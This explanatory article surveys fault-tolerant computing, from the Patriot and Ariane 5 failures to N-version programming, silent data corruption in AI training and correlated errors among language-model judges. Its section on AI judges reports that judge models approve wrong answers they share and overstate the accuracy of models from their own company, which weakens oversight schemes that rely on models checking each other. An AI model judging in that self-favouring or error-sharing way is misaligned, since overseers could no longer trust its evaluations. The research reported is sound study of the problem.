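In a message on 21 February, the office warned Patriot users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate and told them a software change was on its way. The message did not give a number of hours, so a crew that had been running its battery for two days could not tell whether that was very long. Officials told GAO they had presumed that no crew would run a battery long enough for tracking to fail, so they had not thought more detailed guidance was necessary.

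The Seattle Times reported in August 1991 that technicians sent no alert because they considered the problem minor. Its story drew on internal Army documents obtained by The Associated Press. A message probably did go out, as GAO later reported, but in both accounts the technicians did not expect long running times.

The new software had to travel on tape. According to Saǧlam, the tapes left the United States on 23 February and reached Riyadh the next day, but they did not have the highest delivery priority. They arrived in Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

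Regular restarts would have kept Alpha Battery safe that night without the tapes. Restarting the system reset the clock to zero and took 60 to 90 seconds. Doing so every 10 hours would have kept the shift below about 25% and put the radar out of action for at most 0.25% of the time. Installing new software required shutting a battery down for at least one to two hours, and the Army made six such changes during the conflict.

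US regulators handled a similar fault very differently in 2015. Boeing had found in laboratory tests that a software counter in the 787 airliner's generator controls would overflow after 248 days of continuous power. A counter of hundredths of a second reaches 2³¹ in that time, which is probably the cause. If all four main control units had started at the same time, they would shut down together and the aircraft would lose all its alternating current, even in flight. The Federal Aviation Administration ordered airlines to switch the power off at least every 120 days, at an estimated cost of $85 per aircraft each time (Federal Register, 2015).

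That limit was less than half the time to failure, and a mechanic could follow it without understanding the counter. The order was temporary, and the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) replaced it with a requirement to install new software. The regulators had an easier job than the Patriot office, with months to spare and no war. But the Patriot office had everything it needed to state a limit, and it had ten days between receiving the Israeli data and sending its warning.

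### Whether a Patriot would have hit the Scud

A correct clock would probably have let Alpha Battery track the Scud and fire at it, but the soldiers might have died anyway. Skeel ended his article by cautioning that rounding was not the only problem, since people had expressed serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all.

Later investigations strengthened those doubts. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) found strong evidence of a destroyed warhead in only about 9% of engagements, and concluded that the Army had not collected enough data to establish the true rate. The Army's estimate of overall success fell from 96% in March 1991 to 59% in April 1992. Two MIT researchers who studied television footage found no destroyed warheads in 27 to 29 engagements. Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues (1999), in *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War*, reviewed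 both sets of results and judged them incompatible. They also considered most objections to the video analysis weak.

The early confidence came partly from the Patriot computer's own reports of success. According to the House Committee on Governmental Operations' *Performance of the Patriot Missile System*, the computer recorded a "probable kill" when an interceptor exploded near the target's calculated position. It could not detect whether the interceptor had hit anything. On the first day that Patriots operated in Israel, batteries reported hits on warheads that then exploded on the ground.

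## Redundant hardware

Redundancy, meaning extra copies of a machine or circuit, protects mainly against random faults, which affect one copy and leave the others working. A spare computer would not have helped Alpha Battery, because it would have run the same program and made the same clock error.

Two copies of the hardware can detect a random fault. If they do the same calculation and get different results, at least one is wrong, but nobody can tell which, so the usual response is to stop. With three copies, a circuit called a voter can pass on the majority result, so the work can continue. Engineers call this masking the fault.

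UNIVAC I, which the US Census Bureau began using in 1951, had two of each of its main arithmetic circuits, including the adder and the registers that held the numbers it was working on. Both sets ran at once, and the machine compared their results. *The UNIVAC system* (Eckert, Weiner and colleagues, 1951) describes a check for the memory that needed less extra hardware. Each character had six binary digits plus a seventh that made the total number of ones odd. An even total meant that a digit had changed, though two changes in one character would go undetected. The machine checked its entire memory this way every five seconds and stopped if it found an error. This method works for memory because a stored number should stay the same, but an adder produces a new number, so the designers built a second adder to check the result.

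### The arithmetic of a majority vote

In lectures at the California Institute of Technology, von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, worked out how much a vote helps. Suppose each of three machines gives a wrong result with probability q, independently of the others, and the voter never fails. The vote goes wrong if at least two machines are wrong. Exactly two can be wrong in three ways, each with probability q²(1 − q), and all three are wrong with probability q³. The total is

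3q²(1 − q) + q³ = 3q² − 2q³

If three machines are each wrong 1% of the time, independently of one another, their majority vote is wrong about 0.03% of the time, or about 34 times less often than a single machine. Voting helps only if each machine is wrong less than half the time. Three machines that are each wrong 60% of the time produce a wrong majority 65% of the time.

The formula counts every case of two wrong machines as a failure. This is correct if the output is a single yes or no, as in von Neumann's analysis, because two wrong answers must then agree. With longer outputs, two machines with unrelated faults would usually give different wrong answers, and the voter could at least report that there was no majority.

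Suppose one tenth of each machine's failures come from a cause that affects all three at once, such as a power surge or a design fault. If each machine fails with probability q = 0.01, all three fail together with probability 0.001. Each also fails by itself with probability 0.009, which adds 3(0.009)² − 2(0.009)³, or about 0.00024, to the probability that the vote fails. The total is about 0.0012, so voting reduces the failure probability only by a factor of about 8.

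| Failure probability of one machine | Improvement if all failures are independent | Improvement if one tenth are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.6 times | 3.0 times |
| 0.01 | 34 times | 8.1 times |
| 0.001 | 334 times | 9.8 times |
| 0.0001 | 3,334 times | 9.98 times |

The improvement in the last column can never exceed 10, because voting does not correct failures that the machines share. Adding a fourth or fifth machine would not raise that limit. Von Neumann stated the independence assumption explicitly. Without it, he could guarantee only that the vote would be wrong with probability at most 3q, a bound too weak to justify buying three machines.

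### When the voter fails

The voter is a machine too, and von Neumann pointed out that a system can't be more reliable than its last component. If the voter reverses the majority with probability v, the final output is wrong with probability

v + (1 − 2v)(3q² − 2q³)

Suppose three machines vote on a result, each fails independently with probability q = 0.01, and the voter fails with probability v = 0.001. The probability of failure is then about 0.0013, most of it due to the voter. With v = 0.01, it is 0.0103, slightly worse than one machine with no voter. Voting is therefore worthwhile only if the voter is much more reliable than the machines it compares, which is easier to achieve if the voter is also much simpler.

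Von Neumann was more interested in machines in which every component is unreliable, including the voters. If voters err more than a sixth of the time, the result approaches pure chance as voting is repeated, no matter how reliable the inputs are. Even with better voters, his first design roughly tripled the number of components for each step in the longest chain of operations. A chain of 160 steps would have needed about 2 × 10⁷⁶ components, which he compared to the number of electrons in the universe.

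His second design, multiplexing, replaced each wire with a bundle of wires. A signal on at least 93% of the wires meant yes, and a signal on at most 7% meant no. Extra circuits pushed the bundle back toward one extreme and scrambled the wires so that errors stayed independent. He considered a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes, each acting once every 5 millionths of a second and failing one time in 200. To run for eight hours between errors, it would need 14,000 wires in place of each one. He conceded that this was impractical with the technology of the time.

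### Four Shuttle computers and a fifth

The Space Shuttle could not fly without its computers, which controlled the engines and every movable surface. NASA wanted a flight to continue normally after one computer failed and to return safely after a second. Garman (1981) explains in *The "Bug" Heard 'Round the World* that this took four computers because a vote needs three, and three had to be left after the first failure.

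*Computers in Spaceflight* (Tomayko, 1988) estimates that, for computer-controlled aircraft in general, computer failures would destroy three aircraft per million flights with three computers on board and four per billion with four. The fourth computer can reduce losses by a factor of 750 only if almost all failures are independent. If a shared software mistake destroyed one more aircraft per million flights in either case, the totals would be about 4 and 1 per million, and the fourth computer would reduce losses by a factor of only 4.

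During ascent and descent, the four computers ran identical software in step. Designers had first hoped to run them separately and compare answers occasionally, but small differences between the computers' clocks soon put them out of step. Garman gives the example of an instruction to fire a charge on the first cycle after 3:00. If one computer reads its clock as 2:59.999 and another as 3:00.001, they fire on different cycles, although neither is faulty. The computers therefore exchanged short codes whenever they took in data, sent a command or moved to a new task. They also compared a summary of their latest outputs about six times a second, and three mismatches in a row marked a computer as failed.

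NASA built the voting into the hydraulics instead of using a central voter. Each actuator, the device that moves a control surface, had four channels, and if one computer sent a wrong command, the force from the other three channels overpowered it. In the first free-flight landing test, one computer failed just as the orbiter separated from its carrier aircraft, and the crew landed safely with the other three.

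Only the crew could switch off a failed computer, because an automatic system might have shut down all four if a software mistake had made them all report failures.

NASA originally added the Space Shuttle's fifth computer as spare capacity. According to NASA's *Space Shuttle Avionics System*, it became a backup because of concerns about the complexity of keeping the four primary computers in step and about a software error that could disable them all. The idea of giving it separately written software dates from 1976. An astronaut could press a button to hand control to the backup, which could complete an ascent or bring the crew home. IBM wrote the primary software, and Rockwell wrote the backup software with a different operating system. The two still shared their requirements, programming language, compiler and model of computer, and even separately written programs may not fail independently.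 The shared compiler was a risk. Days before a flight in June 1983, an IBM employee found a mistake in its latest release, which programmers had already used on more than 200 flight modules.

On 10 April 1981, about 20 minutes before the Shuttle's first scheduled launch, the backup computer failed to synchronise with the primary computers, and NASA postponed the launch by two days. The mistake was in the primary software, although people first suspected the backup because the primary system had run for 30 hours without any sign of a fault. Two changes to an apparently unrelated subroutine, made one and two years earlier, had created a 1-in-67 chance that the first computer switched on would schedule nearly all its tasks one cycle late. The other three primary computers copied its timing, so comparing the four showed nothing wrong. The backup received some data a cycle earlier than expected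 and ignored it as noise. Restarting the computers fixed the timing.

The mistake would not have endangered the flight. Garman wrote that people on the project still debated whether the backup had made the Shuttle more reliable, because it added complexity and gave the primary programmers something to fall back on. He later told Tomayko that the backup had probably done more harm than good. But the episode also counts in the backup's favour, because the separately written program exposed a mistake that four identical copies could not.

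### Ariane 5

The first Ariane 5 rocket took off from French Guiana on 4 June 1996, veered off course after about 37 seconds and broke up. It had two inertial reference units to measure its orientation and movement, one active and the other ready to take over. Both had the same hardware and ran the same software, most of it from Ariane 4. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) reconstructed what happened from telemetry and the memories of the two units, which searchers recovered near the launch pad.

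Ariane 5's navigation software converted a 64-bit floating-point number, called the horizontal bias, into a 16-bit whole number, which can't exceed 32,767. The horizontal bias depended on the rocket's horizontal velocity, which built up much faster on Ariane 5 than on Ariane 4. When the bias grew too large, the conversion failed and the active navigation unit shut itself down. The backup had shut down for the same reason one cycle (72 milliseconds) earlier. The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go, and the rocket turned so sharply that air pressure tore it apart.

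Programmers had found seven variables for which such conversions could fail, and had protected four. They left the other three, including the horizontal bias, unprotected to keep the computer's load within 80% of its capacity, and because they believed these values were either physically limited or had a large safety margin. The board found no evidence that anyone had checked this belief against trajectory data, and the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification.

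The calculation also served no purpose after liftoff. It helped align the unit before launch, and it kept running for about 40 seconds into the flight because of an old Ariane 4 requirement. On Ariane 4, this let operators restart a countdown quickly if it stopped in its last seconds, which they had done once, in 1989.

Shutting down after an error made sense if the error came from a random fault, because the backup would still work. The board blamed a culture of planning only for random hardware failures. With a design fault, the rule shut down "two still healthy critical units" over a useless result. The Shuttle's designers had avoided this danger by leaving the power switch to the crew. The board suggested the units could have kept sending their best estimates instead, and recommended treating software as faulty until the best available methods show that it is correct.

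In the earlier arithmetic, this fault counts as entirely shared, so the pair of units was no more reliable than one. A ground test with simulated Ariane 5 accelerations would have revealed the problem. The project had planned to include the real units in its full flight simulations, but dropped the plan in 1992 and used software substitutes.

### Processors that give wrong answers without warning

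Most modern computers still protect their memory with extra digits, as UNIVAC did, but few duplicate their arithmetic circuits. A defective processor core can therefore return a wrong result without triggering any alarm, which engineers call silent data corruption.

Google and Meta published the first large reports on the problem in 2021. In one case from Meta's *Mitigating the effects of silent data corruption at scale* (2021), a processor sometimes calculated the size of a non-empty file as 0. The software skipped those files while decompressing data, and they went missing. According to Meta (2022), such errors leave no trace in system logs and may appear only with particular numbers, at certain temperatures or as a chip ages.

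*Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) reports that about 1 in 1,000 machines at Meta are affected. The same chips keep making errors, unlike chips hit by stray radiation. *Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (2025) gives median rates of 820,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking for defective ordinary processors and 916,000 for defective AI accelerators. That is one wrong output every 51 days for the processors and every 45 days for the accelerators. If the errors came at a steady rate, a typical defective chip would pass an hour-long test more than 99.9% of the time.

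Meta (2025) describes three ways of finding such chips. Fleetscanner tests machines during maintenance and takes 45 to 60 days to cover them all. Ripple runs tests lasting from milliseconds to seconds alongside normal work and covers the machines in days. Hardware Sentinel looks for processor cores on which programs crash or raise errors unusually often, so it needs no tests. Meta reports that it does 41% better than the testing methods, but it can only catch errors that eventually cause visible trouble.

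### Corruption in AI training

Training a large AI model can occupy thousands of chips for months, and a wrong number on one chip can spread to the rest. *Gemini* (2023) reports that Google expected silent corruption to affect the training of its first Gemini models every week or two. For a later model, its engineers immediately repeated any training step with suspicious measurements and compared checksums from each chip to locate the fault. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that they repeated about 0.25% of steps and that 6% of the repeats revealed real corruption, or about one in every 6,700 training steps. This method works only if healthy chips give identical results every time, which requires the software to add numbers in the same order.

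*Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how hash checks, which compare short fingerprints of data, traced corruption in a training run to a defective graphics processor. Earlier runs had used the same machine, but its symptoms were subtle because the numbers inside the model were smaller. The checks also exposed software bugs that had made copies of the model diverge.

Google's figure probably misses some corruption, because the most harmful errors may not look suspicious. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) deliberately corrupted 100,000 values at 1% of the training steps in two small language models. Errors in most parts of the calculation sharply raised the loss, the prediction error that training reduces, but the effect mostly faded. Errors in the queries and keys, which determine how much attention a model gives to each earlier token, barely changed the loss at first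 but did the most lasting damage.

Their remedy is to calculate the queries and keys twice and compare the results. For most other parts, their program only checks for values of unusual size and repeats the step if it finds any. On models with about 0.6 and 1 billion parameters, this kept training close to an error-free run and increased the running time by 1.65% to 6.76%, far less than duplicating everything would.

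These experiments used brief faults that flip a few random bits, but real faults can differ. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) simulated faults in a graphics processor in detail and found that single-bit flips were a minority of the bit errors. A lasting defect is a more serious problem for repeated calculation, because the same chip might make the same mistake twice and produce matching results. Repeating the calculation on a different chip would catch this but require moving more data between chips.

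## Independently written programs and shared mistakes

Running one program on several machines does not protect against mistakes in the program, as the Ariane 5 failure showed. N-version programming is meant to catch such design faults by voting. Several teams each write a program from the same specification without talking to each other, all the versions run on every input, and a voter outputs the majority result. Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) and his colleague L. Chen proposed the method in the late 1970s.

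The claimed reliability depends on the versions failing independently. If two programs each fail on one input in 1,000, and their failures are independent, both will fail on only one in a million. Avizienis's "fundamental conjecture" for the method was that separately written versions would be unlikely to make similar errors at the same point. Some advocates concluded that each version could be less reliable than a program used alone would have to be, and one suggested buying software by mail order from hobbyists. The method also seemed to make testing less work, because programmers could run two versions on thousands of inputs and investigate only the disagreements. But this would miss every common-mode failure, in which supposedly independent versions go wrong on the same input.

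Engineers had already used independently written programs to check each other. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected itself if their outputs differed too much. In Gothenburg, railway signals turned red when two programs disagreed. Boeing later decided against separate software versions for its 777. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) explains that keeping the teams apart would have restricted conversations between software and system engineers, which help to catch mistakes in the requirements.

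### Twenty-seven programs for one missile problem

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether independently written programs fail independently. They asked 27 students, 9 at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, to each write a Pascal program for a simplified anti-missile system. The program checked up to 100 radar points against 15 geometric conditions, such as whether certain points fitted inside a circle of a given radius, and combined the answers to decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students could consult any books but could not discuss the project with each other.

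Each student received 15 sample inputs with correct answers. Each finished program then had to pass 200 random tests. The tests were different for each program so that the screening would not remove the same mistakes from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a 28th program that had already been through several million tests. They counted a program as failing on an input if any of its 241 outputs was wrong.

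Individually, the programs were reliable. Six never failed, and the average program failed on about 700 of the million inputs. If they had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs. They actually failed together on 1,255, ten times as many. At least three programs failed on 704 of those inputs, and eight failed on two of them. The excess was about 100 standard deviations, while 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence with 99% confidence.

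Four programmers made the same mistake in numerical analysis by comparing the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. In exact arithmetic this makes no difference, but the cosine hardly changes near zero, so angles of 0 and 0.001 radians have cosines of 1 and 0.9999995. The students had to compare numbers with a supplied function that ignored very small differences, so a program could treat two different angles as equal. The mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of the four programs, although the failures coincided on only eight inputs.

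Another mistake was in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can do this by measuring the angle at one of the points. If the points are on a line, the angle is 180 degrees when that point lies between the other two and 0 when it doesn't. More than one programmer forgot one of these cases. One program failed on 231 inputs for this reason and another on 37, and the first program failed every time the second did.

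About half of the 45 faults that Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. The shared faults they had analysed all occurred at both universities, so a common teacher could not have caused them. The most experienced real-time programmer, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, wrote a program with several of these faults. Knight and Leveson suggested that compilers and tests tend to catch individual slips but leave the misunderstandings that many people share. Most of the unshared faults they described were slips, such as typing `y[i]` for `y[j]`, though that one passed the screening and caused 1,297 failures.

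Voting still helped. Groups of three failed on about 40 inputs per million on average, compared with 700 for single programs. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, the figure for groups of three would have been about 1.

### The dispute with the method's advocates

Avizienis and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, criticised the experiment for years. They considered it a casual classroom exercise with too small a problem and too few acceptance tests, and conjectured that N-version programming done properly would have removed most of the faults. In their own study at UCLA, six teams had each written the same program in a different language. Among the 82 faults removed before acceptance, only one pair was identical.

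Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, objected that the UCLA group had counted identical faults without testing whether the programs failed on the same inputs. Their own programs often failed together because of faults that looked unrelated. They also denied that their programs were poor. The programs' average failure rate was 0.07%, compared with 27% in an earlier UCLA experiment, although the UCLA tests may have used deliberately difficult inputs. The UCLA specification was 64 pages long and theirs was 6, but the UCLA specification prescribed algorithms, which left the teams less room to differ. Meanwhile, a NASA-led study of 20 programs had also rejected the assumption that programs fail independently. Kelly took part in that study, which used a development method close to UCLA's.

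Joseph made a better point about the definition of failure. Knight and Leveson counted a group as failing even if its wrong answers differed and left no majority, and they replied that a system has failed if it gives no answer when one is needed. Who is right depends on the application, since a railway signal can safely turn red but an aircraft about to land may have no equivalent safe state. Knight and Leveson had the stronger case on independence, because their critics offered no statistical test of it. Their conclusion was also narrower than the critics implied, since they had rejected independence for one problem and had not claimed that N-version programming was useless.

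### Why separate teams still fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had by then shown that even perfectly isolated teams should not be expected to fail independently. Let t(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on the input x. Two versions written separately both fail on that input with probability t(x)². The user doesn't know which input will come next, so the overall probability of a joint failure is the average of t² over all inputs:

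E[t²] = E[t]² + Var[t]

Here E means the average and Var the variance, which measures how much t differs between inputs. Independence would give only the first term, E[t]². Variance is never negative, so joint failures are at least as frequent as independence predicts, and exactly as frequent only if every input is equally difficult. When one version fails, the input is probably a hard one, so the other version is more likely to fail too.

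Suppose a version has a 50% chance of failing on each of the hardest 1% of inputs (t = 0.5) and never fails on the rest (t = 0). A single version then fails on 0.5% of inputs on average. If failures were independent, two versions would both fail on 0.005² = 0.0025% of inputs. They actually both fail on 1% × 0.5² = 0.25%, which is 100 times as many. The table also shows the results for lower and higher values of t on the hard inputs.

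| t on the hard 1% of inputs | One version fails | Two fail together | Two together, if independent | Majority of three fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.0001% | 0.028% |
| 0.5 | 0.5% | 0.25% | 0.0025% | 0.5% |
| 0.6 | 0.6% | 0.36% | 0.0036% | 0.648% |

As with redundant machines, a vote of three stops helping at t = 0.5 and makes results worse above that. Even at t = 0.6, the average version is right more than 99% of the time, so a low failure rate doesn't guarantee that voting will help. Eckhardt and Lee also considered a milder case in which no input causes more than 10% of versions to fail and the average failure rate is 1 in 5,000. That system would need 17 versions to bring failures below one in a billion, while the formula that assumes independent failures gives 5.

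Nobody can measure t(x) for a real project, because that would require many versions. The formula also describes the average pair, and a particular pair may do much better or worse. Engineers can therefore learn how reliable a particular system is only by testing it, which becomes impractical for the most critical systems. US regulators want catastrophic failures in airliners to occur less than once in a billion hours. By the statistics that Littlewood and colleagues use, 99% confidence in such a rate would take about 4.6 billion hours of testing without a failure, or more than 500,000 years. If two versions failed independently, engineers could avoid such long tests by testing each version to a modest failure rate and multiplying the two rates. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify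 assuming independence at such low failure rates.

### Making the versions different on purpose

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the argument to forced diversity, in which managers make the teams use different methods, such as different programming languages or ways of testing. Each method then has its own difficulty function, tA or tB, and the probability that both versions fail is

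E[tA] × E[tB] + Cov[tA, tB]

The covariance is positive if programs written with the two methods tend to fail on the same inputs, and negative if they tend to fail on different ones. Suppose programs written with method A fail only on a particular 1% of inputs, and programs written with method B fail only on a different 1%. A version from each method would then never fail together, whereas independent failures would sometimes coincide. Littlewood and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify assuming a negative covariance in a real project, but they expect forced diversity to reduce joint failures even when the covariance is positive.

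The advice to write versions with different methods holds when the methods are about equally good. Suppose that on each of the hardest 1% of inputs, 10% of the versions written with method A fail, as do 50% of those written with method B. On average, two A versions fail together on 0.01% of inputs, and an A and a B version on 0.05%. The mixed pair fails together five times as often, even if the B team works very differently.

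Littlewood and Miller found no equally simple rule for two-out-of-three votes, and forced diversity can even make these votes less reliable. For example, suppose the inputs include three separate groups, each 1% of the total. Versions written with method A always fail on groups 1 and 2, those with method B on groups 2 and 3, and those with method C on groups 1 and 3. Each version fails on 2% of inputs, but a vote among three versions, one from each method, fails on all 3% because two of them are wrong in every group.

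### Coding agents write the missile program

Writing several versions of a program used to take a lot of work, but AI has made it easy. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with coding agents, which are language models equipped with tools to write, run and correct programs. They used the original specification and made 69 attempts with different combinations of five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages (Python, Rust and Pascal). Of these, 48 passed the 200 screening tests. Most of the other 21 produced no usable program or crashed.

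On a million random inputs, 27 of the 48 programs never failed. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 115 inputs, but they did so on 429. Voting in groups of three still reduced failures, from an average of 387 inputs for a single program to 131 for a group. Of the 17,296 possible groups, 11,844 never failed.

The most common mistake was in testing whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, which two of the conditions require. The correct test uses the smallest circle that contains the points, but many programs used the circle that passes through all three. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest circle has a radius of 5, while the one through all three has a radius of 13. If the permitted radius is 6, the points fit, but the faulty programs report that they don't.

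This one mistake explains how the programs could fail together so often and still benefit from voting. The published totals match what we would expect if 18 of the 48 programs shared it and all 18 failed on the same 419 inputs. A group of three gets those inputs wrong only if at least two of its members have the mistake, and 5,406 groups, or 31.3%, do. The average number of failures per group is therefore 0.313 × 419, or 131.

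The shared mistake caused about 157 of the average program's 387 failures, so voting reduced its effect by only a sixth. The other 230 came almost entirely from mistakes unique to individual programs, and voting removed nearly all of those failures. Most came from a single program that failed on 10,469 inputs.

Ron and colleagues seem generous in calling their results the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful. Voting was three times as reliable as the average single program, whereas in 1986 it was about 17 times as reliable. If the programs had failed independently, voting would have left only about 0.3 failures per million. A randomly chosen group of three had a 68% chance of never failing, compared with 56% for a randomly chosen single program. Every program from OpenAI's Codex that passed the screening was free of failures, so a developer who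 had picked that agent system would not have needed a vote.

Using different programming languages did little to prevent shared failures. In 81 of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both programs failed at least once, the two failed on exactly the same inputs. Some of the rarer failures resembled the cosine mistake of 1986. The specification did not make clear which of two angles to compare, and two formulas that agree in exact arithmetic gave different answers with the supplied comparison function.

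### How much of the possible gain voting achieves

A single geometry problem is a narrow basis for conclusions about AI programmers in general. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues used 224 programming-contest problems, twelve models, five languages and three prompt styles in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026). They discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests, ran the rest on about 30 more tests per problem, and simulated votes among three or five programs.

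On average, 88% of single programs passed every test. A vote of three raised this to 90% and a vote of five to 91%. Nogueira and colleagues found that votes of three achieved 43% of the gain expected if the same programs had failed independently, and votes of five achieved 44%. When all the programs came from one model, the figures were 27% and 24%. Mixing languages helped a little, but mixing prompts hardly helped, even though one of them asked for unconventional solutions.

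| Programs in the vote | Share of the independent gain, three programs | Share of the independent gain, five programs |
|---|---|---|
| All combinations | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| All from one model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| From at least two models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| All in one language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| In at least two languages | 0.44 | 0.44 |

The best mixture of two models got 97% of its answers completely right, but the stronger of the two got 98% by itself. In votes of five, the least correlated pair achieved 69% of the gain that independent errors would have given.

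Nogueira and colleagues also read roughly 650 faulty programs. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most of these programs had the same underlying fault. They relied on totals, such as the size of a grid, when the answer depended on how the values were arranged.

The comparison with independence is rather strict, because it treats all tests within a problem as equally difficult. Eckhardt and Lee argued that some correlation is unavoidable when difficulty varies. The twelve models were also much weaker than the strongest ones available in 2026. The stronger models among the twelve had less in common with the others, so better models might gain more from voting, although measurements of AI models as judges suggest the opposite.

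### AI judges that make the same mistakes

Developers often use one language model to grade another's answers, and several proposals for scalable oversight, including debate between AI models, rely on one model exposing another's mistakes. A shared error is especially harmful here because the judge will approve it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes this effect in tests where a judge model graded other models' answers by comparing them with its own. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. Some judges also markedly overstated the accuracy of models from their own company.

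A panel of judges is the equivalent of an N-version vote. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. To express how much the judges' errors overlapped, Kohli used a formula from survey statistics. If k judges have errors with an average correlation of r, they are worth

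k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent judges. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. With that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1/0.391, or 2.6.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. When the judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9% of the time. The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of questions, and the best single judge on 71.8%. A majority of independent judges of the same quality would have been right on about 94%. Kohli also tried more sophisticated ways of combining the votes, but they closed at most 11% of this gap.

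Some of these errors may be disputable, since people disagree on many of the questions, and nine models that all reject a narrow human majority are not obviously wrong. But the panel was also worth only 2.0 independent judges on a different task, choosing the better of two answers, where its accuracy was about 93%.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a weaker correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent ones. The correlation was stronger among the most accurate models, even when they came from different companies, possibly because better models no longer make easy mistakes and their remaining errors fall on the same hard or ambiguous cases. Using a different type of model may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with cheaper models built for making decisions,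 and reports that the language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. The data could not separate the possible causes, which include shared training, overly literal reading and disagreement among the human graders.

Shared errors can also change which AI system appears better. In up to 28% of the comparisons that Hossain and colleagues made, one system seemed significantly better only if they ignored the correlation between judges. They recommend first running the judges on a small set of examples with trusted answers, to measure how accurate the judges are and which mistakes they share.

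## Test suites for numerical software

Testers of numerical software need answers they can trust, and these are scarce. As Kahan put it to Woehr, "How do you know the answer is wrong unless you know the right answer?" In his experience, the answer that testers thought was right was wrong about half the time. As a young man sharing a computer with colleagues, he looked into their results when something seemed odd to him, and in one case in three they were significantly less accurate than the colleague believed.

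Programmers have found several ways to test a program without knowing the right answer for most inputs. They can build problems around a known solution, calculate reference answers with far more digits, check relations that must hold between outputs, and choose inputs where mistakes are most likely.

### Answers known in advance

To test a program that solves equations, a tester can choose the solution first and calculate the right-hand side from it. The same method works in statistics. Stata, which makes statistics software, has published its results on a dataset of 1,001 numbers, built so that their mean is exactly 10,000,000.2 and their standard deviation exactly 0.1. One number equals the mean, 500 are 10,000,000.1, and 500 are 10,000,000.3. The last 1,000 each differ from the mean by 0.1, so the squared deviations add up to 10. Dividing by 1,000 (one less than the number of values) gives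 a variance of 0.01, and so a standard deviation of 0.1.

A common formula fails badly on this simple calculation. NIST's *Univariate Summary Statistics* warns against the "old desk calculator formula", which adds up the squares of the raw numbers and subtracts the number of values times the squared mean. Here, both quantities are about 10¹⁷, where double-precision numbers are 16 apart. Their difference should be 10 but can only come out as a multiple of 16, so the computed standard deviation is at best 0 or 0.126. If the difference comes out negative, it has no real square root.

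A program that subtracts the mean from each number before squaring gets about eight digits right. It can't do much better, because the machine already rounded 10,000,000.1 when it stored the number.

Real data seldom have such convenient answers. In 1997 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a collection of reference problems, and its *Statistical Reference Datasets (StRD)* describes how staff certified the answers to 58 of them. For averages, analysis of variance and linear regression, they programmed simple methods and carried 500 digits throughout, so a calculation could lose 400 digits to rounding and still have 100 correct ones.

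Nonlinear regression was harder because programs have to search for the best fit. NIST certified the best solutions available after at least two algorithms and two software packages had agreed on them. These values are somewhat less certain than the others because separately written programs can share a mistake.

Users usually score a package by its number of correct digits, which Stata calculates from the relative error in its published results. If c is the computed value and t the certified one, the score is

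−log₁₀(|c − t| / |t|)

A standard deviation of 0.126 instead of 0.1 scores about 0.6, so not even the first digit is reliable.

In 1999, B. D. McCullough and Berry Wilson published an audit of Microsoft's Excel 97 based partly on the NIST datasets. They found its estimation, random numbers and probability distributions inadequate, and advised people not to use it for statistics. Microsoft left many of the faults in the next two versions. Excel 2003 replaced the desk-calculator formula, but its new random-number generator, which should have returned numbers between 0 and 1, sometimes returned negative numbers until Microsoft issued a patch.

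### Relations between outputs

A tester who doesn't know the value of sin x or cos x still knows that sin²x + cos²x = 1. Software engineers call this kind of check a metamorphic test. It compares a program's outputs with each other instead of with a reference answer, so a tester can run it on any input. Kahan recommended similar checks for physical simulations. If the problem is symmetrical, the solution should be too, and if energy or momentum should stay constant, the tester can check whether the computed total changes.

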